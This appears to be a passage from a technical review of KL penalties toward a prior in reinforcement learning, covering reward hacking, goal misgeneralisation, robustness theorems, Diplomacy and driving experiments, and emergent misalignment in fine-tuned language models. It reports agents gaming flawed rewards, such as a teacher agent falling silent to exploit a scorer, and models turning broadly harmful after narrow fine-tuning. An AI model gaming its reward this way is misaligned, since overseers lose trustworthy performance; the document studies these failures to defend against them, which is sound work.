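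More records help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the paper shows that this number falls extremely slowly. The length of the program matters more. The program has to describe the reward and a search for the best action, and every 100 bits can add as much as 69 nats, so the argument is strong only if the program is short. The idealised imitator also can't be built, and real networks may behave differently.

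To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, a large open language model, played the student and was also the teacher's prior. The reward was a second model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers designed the agent so that its divergence from the prior over a 256-token episode could not exceed a budget of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

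When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then answered with silence too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, making it a safer source of reward than real conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript consisted of silence, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the trained teacher's in 85% of pairs at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

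A divergence of 10 nats would be consistent with a habit found in about 1 of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real transcripts stay silent even that often, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's behaviour than from the model's imitation of it.

They describe these limits as fairly tight, which I think is an overstatement. By the bound in the previous section, choosing the best of several answers can't produce a divergence of 10 nats unless there are at least about 60,000 answers to choose from. The experiment is better evidence for their advice to track the total divergence instead of the average per token. When they lengthened the conversations and kept the budget fixed, the average per token fell, but silence was as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20.

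Cohen and colleagues propose a prior that makes the agent ask for help when it is unsure. The prior combines several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the probability of accepting a new kind of bribe at 0, 0.01 and 0.2, and otherwise refuse. The lowest values are 0 for accepting and 0.8 for refusing, and the prior assigns the remaining 0.2 to asking a person. If one of the models is correct, the agent's divergence from the real people can't exceed its divergence from this prior. Nobody knows how to compute such a prior exactly for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested an approximation.

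### Similar actions that lead to different places

An agent can also stay close to the prior in every decision and still end up in situations that the prior would never have reached. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained pump usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy (their term for the prior), but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

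As a simplified example, suppose the base policy's doses average 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and the trained policy's average 9.5. The divergence is about 0.03 nats per dose. After 400 doses the patient is 200 units short, while the standard deviation of the base policy's total is only about 40 units. The problem is visible in the summed divergence of 12.5 nats but not in the average per dose.

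Laidlaw and colleagues compare the *occupancy measures* of the two policies instead. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. They measure the difference between the trained policy's μ and the base policy's μ0 with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = average of ( μ/μ0 − 1 ) over the trained policy's own visits

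χ² divergence penalises actions that the base policy rarely takes much more heavily than KL divergence does. If training raises an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.13, the KL divergence is about half a nat and the χ² divergence is about 16. If it raises the probability to 1, they are 6.9 nats and 999.

A theorem connects this measure to reward hacking. Let r be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, measured over what the base policy does. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the base policy,

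gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in training reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the training reward at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss. The paper also proves that almost all penalties on action probabilities are unable to give a guarantee of this kind.

The experiments used a chat model and four simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, for example, the reward is average speed, and the agent learns to block a slip road with its cars so that motorway traffic moves faster. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

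| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| χ² penalty on states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
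| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions beat the penalty on actions alone in all four tasks. In the insulin task, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, it prevented hacking but achieved only 11% of the possible improvement. Traffic was the only task where penalising states alone did clearly worse than penalising actions.

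These results use the best weight for each method. Choosing that weight requires the true reward, which a designer normally can't see. The method based on occupancy measures also needs an additional network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart, because nobody can calculate those measures directly in a large task. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chat model that gives one answer per prompt, but they differ when the model holds long conversations or uses tools.

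Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak and calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. In the example, this worst case is a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5 at χ² = 1, but still a loss at χ² = 4. They train the agent against this worst case and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all their environments. Both methods depend on the designer's estimate of r.

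A designer can catch this failure by plotting the quantities that matter in the task, such as glucose levels, next to their range under the base policy. If they move outside that range while the divergence per step stays low, the agent's small changes are accumulating.

### A weak prior holds the agent back

In all the failures so far, the agent changes too much. The penalty can also keep the agent from improving if the prior is poor at the task. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to draw a requested number of objects, with examples of one to nine, and then asked for ten. The starting model got this right 1% of the time. After 2,000 training steps, the success rate was 9% with a KL weight of 0.04, 27% with 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. A sign of this problem is that the reward levels off early but keeps rising in a run with a lighter penalty.

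GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy. It ranks each batch of images by the training reward and by two other reward models. An image's score is suspect when the image ranks much higher on the training reward than on the others, and GARDO penalises roughly the most suspect 10%. It also resets the reference periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others in their group. With all three changes, the success rate at drawing ten objects was 38%.

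The next table is from a related task in which the generator must follow complex instructions. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training | Score on the trained task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

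The GARDO paper (He et al.) concludes that its method prevents hacking without slowing learning. The diversity results support this, but the model trained with GARDO has a lower HPSv3 score than the starting model, while the one trained with the ordinary penalty has a higher score. Two of the paper's five quality measures are also less independent than they look, because GARDO uses the models that produce them to choose which images to penalise.

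A gate of this kind suits a designer who mainly worries about errors in the reward. It would do little to keep an officer honest unless one of the other models measured honesty. If all of them measured money, they would all give a bribe a high score, and the gate would not stop the officer from taking it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that a KL penalty can work when the reference policy performs well enough. For tasks without such a reference, they repair the reward instead. They train an agent on the flawed reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference's, learn a correction to add to the reward, and repeat the cycle. Where the flawed reward already ranks two runs correctly, they aim to keep the correction near zero. Where the ranking is wrong, they favour lowering the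 worse run's score, assuming that most bad rewards are too generous.

The reference here can be mediocre because it only has to provide a useful contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method needs far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. In their experiments, though, a formula generated the preferences from the true reward, and real people would be less consistent.

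### Where the penalty does limit hacking

An ordinary KL penalty can still help. In the traffic task, the agent with no penalty scored about 25 times worse than the base policy, while the agent with a KL penalty on its actions did better than the base policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chat experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on it, training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, and training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The χ² version did only slightly better, at 16.94. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a language model as judge, the penalty also kept a model from fooling the judge almost every time.

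In these cases the reward was a reasonable guide to behaviour near the prior, and the prior was safe. An agent can then improve by moving a short distance from the prior, and the penalty stops it before the reward becomes misleading. The insulin pump had a safe prior too, so those two conditions aren't enough when small changes accumulate over a long task.

An officer whose reward includes the bribe doesn't meet the first condition. The reward favours corruption from the first step, so even a small update towards more reward makes the officer more corrupt. The penalty can slow and limit this change, but a designer who can correct the reward should do that as well.

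### What to log

1. **The total divergence of each episode, and its maximum.** An average of 0.5 nats can mean that every episode changed a little or that a few changed completely. In the earlier example of an officer who asks for bribes, the log ratio is about 4.8 in the 13% of episodes where it asks and about −0.1 in the rest. The average hides this split, but a histogram shows it at once. The designer should read the episodes at the top end, and note which token or action in each has the largest log ratio, since an agent may pay most of the cost at the moment it switches to a new habit.

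2. **The disposition, measured apart from the reward.** At regular intervals, the designer can run the current policy on a fixed set of episodes and count how often it does the thing in question. The set need not be large to catch a serious change. If the officer asks for a bribe in 13% of conversations, 50 conversations will almost certainly include at least one case. Detecting a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300. The designer should keep separate counts for small and large temptations.

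3. **Human judgements that play no part in training.** Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't replace them. Suppose that in one world every answer the verifier accepts is correct, and in another some are hacks. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the two training runs produce the same prompts, answers, rewards and gradients, so no program that sees only this record can tell which world it is in.

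People can check only a sample of episodes, and it makes sense to check the suspicious ones most often. The raw share of bad cases in the sample will then be too high. Moya and colleagues correct for this by weighting each bad case by the inverse of its chance of being audited. Suppose auditors check all of the 100 episodes with the highest log ratios and find 20 bad ones, then check 45 of the other 900 at random and find one. That one had a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so it counts as 20. The estimated rate is therefore 40 in 1,000, or 4%, whereas the raw share is 21 of 145, or 14%.

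The designer should plot all three against the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the human judgements or the disposition get worse, the designer should keep a checkpoint from before the decline began.

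## Testing whether the disposition holds in new situations

A training log covers only the situations that came up in training. An officer that refuses bribes in those situations has a disposition to refuse them only if it also refuses them in new situations, and the penalty gives the designer little assurance that it will.

### States that training never reaches

The penalty weights each state by how often the agent visits it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, for example, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train simulated cars with an objective that averages the KL divergence over the states the current policy reaches. What the policy does in states the agent never reaches therefore has no effect on the objective.

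Rare states have very little effect on the training objective. Suppose that one bribe in 10,000 is worth 3, the rest are worth 1, and the officer can see the amount. With β = 1, the best policy accepts 69.1% of the large bribes. Accepting all of them lowers the objective by 0.37 per large bribe, but by only 0.00004 averaged over all bribes. Random noise in the training updates can easily hide a difference that small.

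The officer's behaviour in rare or unvisited states depends on how its network generalises. The network uses the same weights in every state, so training on small bribes also changes its response to large ones, possibly in a way the designer doesn't want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same actions in training, so no measure of training behaviour could have distinguished them.

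A prior doesn't remove this ambiguity. If every bribe in training comes in an envelope, an officer that refuses bribes and an officer that refuses envelopes receive the same reward and penalty. They behave differently only when somebody offers a bribe by bank transfer or hands over a passport in an envelope.

When the prior is learned, both the prior network and the agent's policy network have to generalise. Cornelisse and colleagues found that 30 minutes of recorded driving was enough for a useful prior, but their agents then trained for 20 billion simulated steps. The recordings didn't cover most of the situations the agents met, so the penalty pulled the agents towards what the prior network had extrapolated from the recordings. In situations that were in neither the recordings nor the training, the agents' behaviour is a further extrapolation.

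A designer can extend the penalty to some states that the agent doesn't visit in training. The penalty only compares two sets of probabilities, so the training program can calculate it for any state that someone can write down, including bribes of 10 or 100 that no traveller in the simulation offers. These extra states carry no reward, so the best policy in them is the prior, and the officer would learn to accept 10% of such bribes. The penalty then covers more situations, but it still doesn't cover kinds of bribe that the designer didn't think of.

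The designer can test whether the officer kept its habit only by freezing the policy. If the designer retrains the officer with larger bribes, the result again follows from the formula for π*.

A third arrangement reapplies the prior every time the agent chooses an action. Such an officer would estimate the value of the bribe and multiply the prior by the exponential from the formula. It would accept a bribe of 3 with probability 0.691 even if it had never seen one. Its behaviour is more predictable than a frozen network's if the prior and the value estimates are still accurate in the new situation.

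### What the robustness theorems guarantee

Several papers prove that regularised policies are robust to changes in the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) considers an imaginary adversary that tries to make the agent's rewards as low as possible but is penalised for moving them away from the original ones. The paper proves that the best regularised policy is also a best policy for an ordinary problem with the adversary's rewards. The result holds for any convex regularisation penalty. This includes the Agder squared error, calculated in each state, if that error counts towards the return.

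Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward changes a KL penalty protects against. Let Δ(a) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward for action a. The change is within the protected set if, in every state,

Σ π0(a) · exp( Δ(a)/β ) ≤ 1

The worst change in the set is Δ(a) = β · ln( π(a)/π0(a) ). For the officer with a bribe of 1 and β = 1, it cuts the reward for accepting by 0.84 and raises the reward for refusing by 0.16. Both actions then earn 0.159, so the officer can't do better by changing its probabilities. Its penalised objective has the same value, and the theorem guarantees that its expected reward is at least 0.159 under every change in the set.

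The theorem guarantees the officer a minimum return, but it doesn't guarantee how the officer behaves. Raising the bribe to 3 is a permitted change because it only makes the officer richer, and an officer that took every such bribe would earn far more than the guaranteed minimum. The theorem also assumes that the policy stays the same while the rewards change. If the officer can see the size of the bribe, a bribe of 3 is a new state, and the theorem doesn't cover what the network does in that state.

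The protected set also excludes some ordinary changes. Suppose a new fine makes accepting worth −1 while refusing is still worth 0. The sum in the condition is then 1.64, which is too high, and refusing would have to earn at least 1.24 for the change to qualify. Any cut in the reward for accepting falls outside the set unless the reward for refusing rises. An officer that still accepts 23.2% of bribes after the new fine earns −0.232 on average, well below the guaranteed minimum.

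Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study the entropy bonus, including under changes in how the environment responds to actions. In their opening example, a simulated robot learns to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then add a barrier. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes, some of which avoided the barrier. The agent trained without it always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier.

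Their theorem for such changes requires the agent to train on a pessimistic version of the reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Calculating that term generally requires knowledge of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the entropy weight must be fairly large for the agent to be robust. The robustness comes from the variety in the agent's behaviour, which helps a robot find a way round a barrier but makes an officer take more bribes.

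Eysenbach and Levine say that an entropy bonus doesn't make an agent robust with respect to the reward it trained on, while Brekelmans and colleagues say that it does if one writes the bonus as a divergence from a uniform prior. Both versions produce the same policy but guarantee different minimums, so the disagreement is only about how to state the guarantee. The entropy version counts the bonus as part of the guaranteed amount, which is then higher than the agent's expected reward, so even the original reward fails the test.

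### Diplomacy games with people

The closest evidence on new partners comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move at the same time. Players need one another's support to advance, so a program that ignores human conventions does badly even if it calculates well. The experiments used a version without conversation, in which players can signal only through their moves.

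In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a prior to imitate human games, then built a program that chose its moves by looking one turn ahead, with a KL penalty for departing from the prior. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the program predicted the moves in 226 unseen human games about as accurately as the prior did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the prior. Without the penalty, it scored well but predicted human moves poorly.

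The chess results include a test on a slightly different population of players. Adding lookahead to a prior cloned from players of one strength improved predictions of those players' moves, and it improved predictions of stronger players' moves even more. This suggests that a human prior can remain useful for people who differ somewhat from those it learned from. However, the test used recorded games, so nobody had to respond to the program.

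In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a program called Diplodocus with a KL penalty towards a fixed human prior. It learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. They then tested programs in 200 games, each with one program and six human players. The players knew that a program was taking part but not which player it was. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts.

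| Program | Training | Mean score (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human prior | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a range of weights that extends lower | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat six cloned humans | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3% |

An equal share of the score would be 14.3%, so DORA did about as well as an average player and Diplodocus did nearly twice as well. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points with a standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over BRBot is only 4 points with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

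Diplodocus had trained only against copies of itself, so the people in the tournament were new partners. Their style of play was less new, because the prior was a model of human players. Diplodocus also used the prior on every turn of the tournament. Its success is therefore evidence for applying a prior during play, but weaker evidence about how a frozen policy would perform without one.

Besides the penalty, DORA differs from Diplodocus in its search method and in starting without human data. DNVI is a closer comparison because it began self-play with networks trained on human games but had no penalty to keep it close to human play. When the researchers gave all the programs the same search method, DNVI scored far worse than Diplodocus-High against human-like programs and was far worse at predicting human moves. Starting from human play was not enough, because DNVI drifted away from it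 as training continued.

A high score at Diplomacy is evidence of skill, which the reward already encourages. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to judge the programs' moves without knowing which program made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Three opinions are weak evidence, but they concern the program's character more directly than its score does.

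### Driving among recorded drivers

Experiments with simulated cars come closer to testing a frozen policy, since the prior is not used after training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a prior from 30 minutes of human driving. They trained their agents in 200 traffic scenes and tested them in 10,000 others. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and 0 otherwise, and were removed from the scene if they crashed or left the road.

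During training, each car shared the road with copies of itself. In the tests, the other vehicles were either copies of the car or replays of human driving. The table gives the collision rate for each combination of scenes and other vehicles.

| Agent | Old scenes, copies | New scenes, copies | Old scenes, recorded people | New scenes, recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0% | 8.9% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
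| KL penalty | 3.0% | 6.4% | 10.1% | 14.7% |
| Prior alone | 14.0% | 14.1% | 12.0% | 14.4% |

Changing the partners hurt performance much more than changing the scenes did, and the penalty reduced that harm. In the old scenes, replacing copies with recorded people raised the collision rate by 20 points without the penalty and by 7 points with it.

The last row shows why it is worth testing the prior by itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that their regularised agent had fewer collisions with recorded drivers than the prior did. This was true in the training scenes, but the two were about equal in the new scenes. Reinforcement learning still made the agent more competent there. The regularised agent reached its destination 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the prior and 67% for the agent without a penalty.

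Cornelisse and Vinitsky also compared the cars' paths with those of the human drivers. The average error was 0.54 for the regularised agent and 1.32 for the unregularised agent, but these figures come from the training scenes. The collision results in the new scenes suggest that some of the human style carried over, but they don't measure style directly.

Cornelisse and colleagues later trained similar agents for much longer and tested them with recorded drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes. They separated collisions that the agent caused from those in which a replayed car ran into it.

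| Result in unseen scenes with recorded drivers | No penalty | Prior from 30 minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the agent | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the destination safely | 96.7% | 96.8% |

With the penalty, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions, but cars left the road more than twice as often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. A designer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the prior had no effect. The remaining collisions were also milder. Of the collisions the regularised agent caused, 2.0% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the penalty.

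The regularised cars kept longer distances, gave way at junctions and took 64 steps on average to finish, compared with 38 for the others. This behaviour looks like a trait that carried over to unseen scenes. It was less reliable in the 200 most difficult scenes, where regularised agents caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, although they still did better than agents without a penalty.

The test partners in both driving studies were new drivers from a familiar population, because the recordings came from the same collection as the data for the prior. They were also replayed, so they couldn't brake for a car that pulled out or take advantage of one that always gave way. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question how well results with such partners carry over to real roads.

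Training partners also affected the results. Some of Cornelisse and colleagues' agents, which trained directly with recorded drivers, caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with such drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. A result with one kind of partner is therefore a poor guide to behaviour with another.

The incentives in the Diplomacy and driving experiments never opposed the trait. Human-like play helps a program win Diplomacy with people, and human-like driving helps a car avoid hitting them. An officer, however, loses money every time it is honest. The experiments therefore support using a human prior when partners change, but they do not show whether the same method keeps an agent honest when dishonesty becomes more profitable.

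### Five agents to compare

A better test would measure the effect of the prior separately from the effects of the reward, the training algorithm and variety in general. That would require five kinds of agent, all with the same network. They would also all have the same amount of training, except for the agent that is the prior acting alone.

| Agent | What a comparison with the full method reveals |
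|---|---|
| No penalty | How the agent behaves if only the task reward guides it |
| Uniform prior | Whether any pressure towards varied behaviour would do as well |
| Matched reward | Whether a fine or bonus would produce a habit that lasts as long |
| Prior alone | Whether the reward strengthened or weakened the trait |
| Full method | – |

The test should include the uniform prior because it accounted for most of the improvement in overall success in *Fog of Love*. No experiment described so far includes all five agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky included three of them, but not the uniform prior or the matched reward.

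The matched reward takes the most care to set up. The designer should adjust the fine until the agent trained with it refuses bribes as often in training as the agent trained with the full method. If one agent refuses 95% of bribes in training and the other 77%, a difference between them in new situations may only reflect that earlier difference.

The designer needs both a fine of 2.2 and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 to match the officer's acceptance rate of 23.2%. Together, these are the KL penalty written as a reward, so the two agents have the same objective and any difference between them is due to chance. The comparison becomes informative with a squared-error penalty, or in a longer task where the penalty appears only in the actor's loss.

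If training starts from a copy of the prior, the designer should add a sixth agent with the same starting point but no penalty. DNVI was such an agent in Diplomacy, and its drift showed that the starting point couldn't explain Diplodocus's results.

### Three changes to make after training

Ghasemi and Crowley propose two tests of what they call *disposition retention*, one that reverses the agent's incentives and one that gives it new partners. New states are worth testing separately, because an agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting even if its incentives and partners stay the same. The designer should freeze every policy first and change one thing at a time, so that the cause of a failure is clear.

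Some changes to the state should be irrelevant to the trait, such as a different envelope colour or document order. Others should test the trait over a wider range, such as a larger bribe or a favour in place of money. The designer should check that the training data contains nothing equivalent to each change.

The test also has to distinguish honesty from confusion. An officer that picks at random among eight actions accepts 12.5% of bribes, so an agent that can't act competently in a new situation can look more honest than one that can. The test can check for this by measuring how well the agent does the rest of its job in the same states. It can also include payments the officer should accept, such as a legitimate visa fee, because an officer that refuses those too has not learned to refuse bribes in particular.

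If the designer reverses the incentives by editing only the reward function, a frozen policy that doesn't observe the reward will behave exactly as before. This would look like perfect retention, but it wouldn't be evidence that the disposition holds in new situations.

The agent therefore has to see the new incentive and to have learned that such information matters. For example, the officer's screen could show the current chance of arrest, which could vary during training between 10% and 60%, a range in which bribery is only sometimes worthwhile. An agent trained without the regularisation penalty would learn to take bribes when the displayed risk is low. The designer could then set the display to 0% and test whether the regularised officer resists bribes better than that agent does. With a bribe of 1 and β = 1, an officer retrained at 0% would accept with probability 0.232, which can serve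 as a benchmark for the frozen officer.

Retraining under the reversed incentive is a separate experiment that measures how quickly the agent loses the disposition. The designer should say whether the penalty stays on during retraining, because an active penalty continues to train the disposition.

One test is to give the agent new partners. The mildest change is to use partners from another training run of the same method. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest this, as well as rule-based drivers that react to the agent and people driving in virtual reality. For the officer, a harder test would include a colleague who takes bribes openly or a traveller who raises the offer after each refusal. A recording can't play either partner, because it doesn't respond to the agent.

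### How many trials to run

Suppose the frozen officer refuses 160 of 200 bribes in the new situations. Its refusal rate is 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.028. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.745 to 0.855. If the designer had promised a rate of at least 0.75, this result would not quite establish that rate, because the interval extends slightly below 0.75.

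The standard-error formula fails when the officer refuses every bribe, because it gives zero. The designer can instead find the lapse rate x at which 200 refusals in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − x)^200 = 0.05 gives about 1.5%. An officer who refused all 200 bribes could therefore still take 150 out of 10,000. Ruling out a lapse rate above 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a lapse.

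These calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the range of situations the designer cares about. Offering the same officer the same bribe 200 times only estimates the policy's probability of refusing in one state, which the designer of a small agent can read directly from the network. A better test is to use 200 different situations, read the probability of refusal in each, and inspect the lowest probabilities, which an average can hide.

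Training runs also differ, and we can't measure how much by running more trials of one agent. Suppose that five runs with different random seeds produce officers with refusal rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, each measured in 200 situations. Treating these as 1,000 independent trials gives an interval from 0.775 to 0.825. But we usually want to know how well the training method works, and for that the sample size is five. The standard deviation across runs is 0.146, and the interval for the mean is about 0.62 to 0.98. Adding seeds would narrow this interval much more than adding trials.

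Comparing agents takes even more data. If the full method refuses 160 of 200 bribes and the matched-reward agent refuses 140, the difference in refusal rates is 0.10, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 0.80 against 0.75, requires about 1,100 trials per agent, before allowing for variation between seeds.

Comparing the full method with four other agents under three changes produces twelve comparisons. If the prior had no effect and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The designer should therefore choose the main comparison before the test. For an officer that has to stay honest when bribery is rewarded, the natural choice is the full method against the matched reward under reversed incentives.

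## Evidence from language models on unfamiliar prompts and after further training

A developer can apply a penalty only to the prompts used in training, but the finished model will answer many others. To test its behaviour on those, researchers usually fine-tune a well-behaved model on one narrow topic and then ask it about something else. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers, not to increase a reward as in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty can be added to either kind of training, but results from one may not apply to the other.

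### Bad advice on one topic, bad conduct on others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), it appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's.

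The effect may be less general than these figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, which were from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and had more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced it more easily, but found that it depended on minor features of the training data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because of a difference in response lengths.

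Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used the effect to test a KL penalty on prompts it didn't cover. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The penalty measured divergence from the original model only on this data. They then asked the fine-tuned models 24 general questions and had another language model grade the answers.

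They compared the penalty with several other defences:

- A *persona vector* pushes the network's internal activity in an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the harmful answers.
- An *inoculation prompt* tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. The developer removes this prompt afterwards.
- *Interleaving* mixes harmless examples into the training data. One version selects examples to which misaligned models give much lower probability than an aligned model does. Another uses the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts.

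The table gives the smaller model's results in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The second column, harmful answers on the trained topic, shows how much the model learned from its data, so a good defence lowers the first column without lowering the second.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained topic | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
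| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 3.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| 5% answers from the original model | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 |

At β = 0.1, the weight that Kaczér and colleagues chose for their main comparison, the penalty removed about nine tenths of the general misconduct. But the model also learned only about half as much from its data, and anything that slows learning might have the same effect. At β = 0.03, the model learned almost as much as it did with no defence, and general misconduct still fell by 43%. The penalty therefore seems to do more than slow learning, although more than half of the misconduct remained at this weight.

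The right control would be a model trained without a penalty and stopped once it had learned the same amount. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests such a control could do well. In most of its cases, stopping early avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. These figures come from other models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the table.

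Most of Kaczér and colleagues' scores also come from single runs. For the legal data at β = 0.1, the paper gives general misalignment as 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in another, presumably from separate runs. That difference is small compared with the 25.3% without a defence, but large enough to make the ranking of the better methods uncertain.

The experiment can't show how much the reference model's good character mattered, because every KL run used the same well-behaved reference. Another run could penalise divergence from a model that gives good legal advice but behaves badly elsewhere. If the trained model's general conduct stayed just as good, the penalty would be working by resisting change, whatever the reference's character.

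### Where the model is compared with its reference

A simplified network shows why a penalty on legal questions protects behaviour on other questions indirectly. Suppose the log odds of harmful legal advice are −5 + s + n, and the log odds of a harmful answer to a general question are −7 + s. Here s represents general bad character, n represents a habit confined to law, and both start at zero.

If training raises s and n by 3 each, the model gives harmful legal advice 73% of the time and harmful general answers 1.8% of the time. A penalty on the legal questions depends only on the sum s + n, so it doesn't favour raising one over the other. If the penalty halves both increases, the rates fall to 12% and 0.4%, and the model has lost most of what it learned. Ordinary prompts mixed into the training data affect only s. If they hold s at zero, n can rise to 6, and the model still gives harmful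 legal advice 73% of the time but gives harmful general answers only 0.1% of the time.

This would explain why interleaving leaves the trained behaviour intact. It also fits an explanation, which Kaczér and colleagues attribute to Soligo and colleagues, that becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the network than becoming bad on one topic. In the example, raising both numbers by 3 gives a squared change of 18, compared with 36 for raising n alone by 6.

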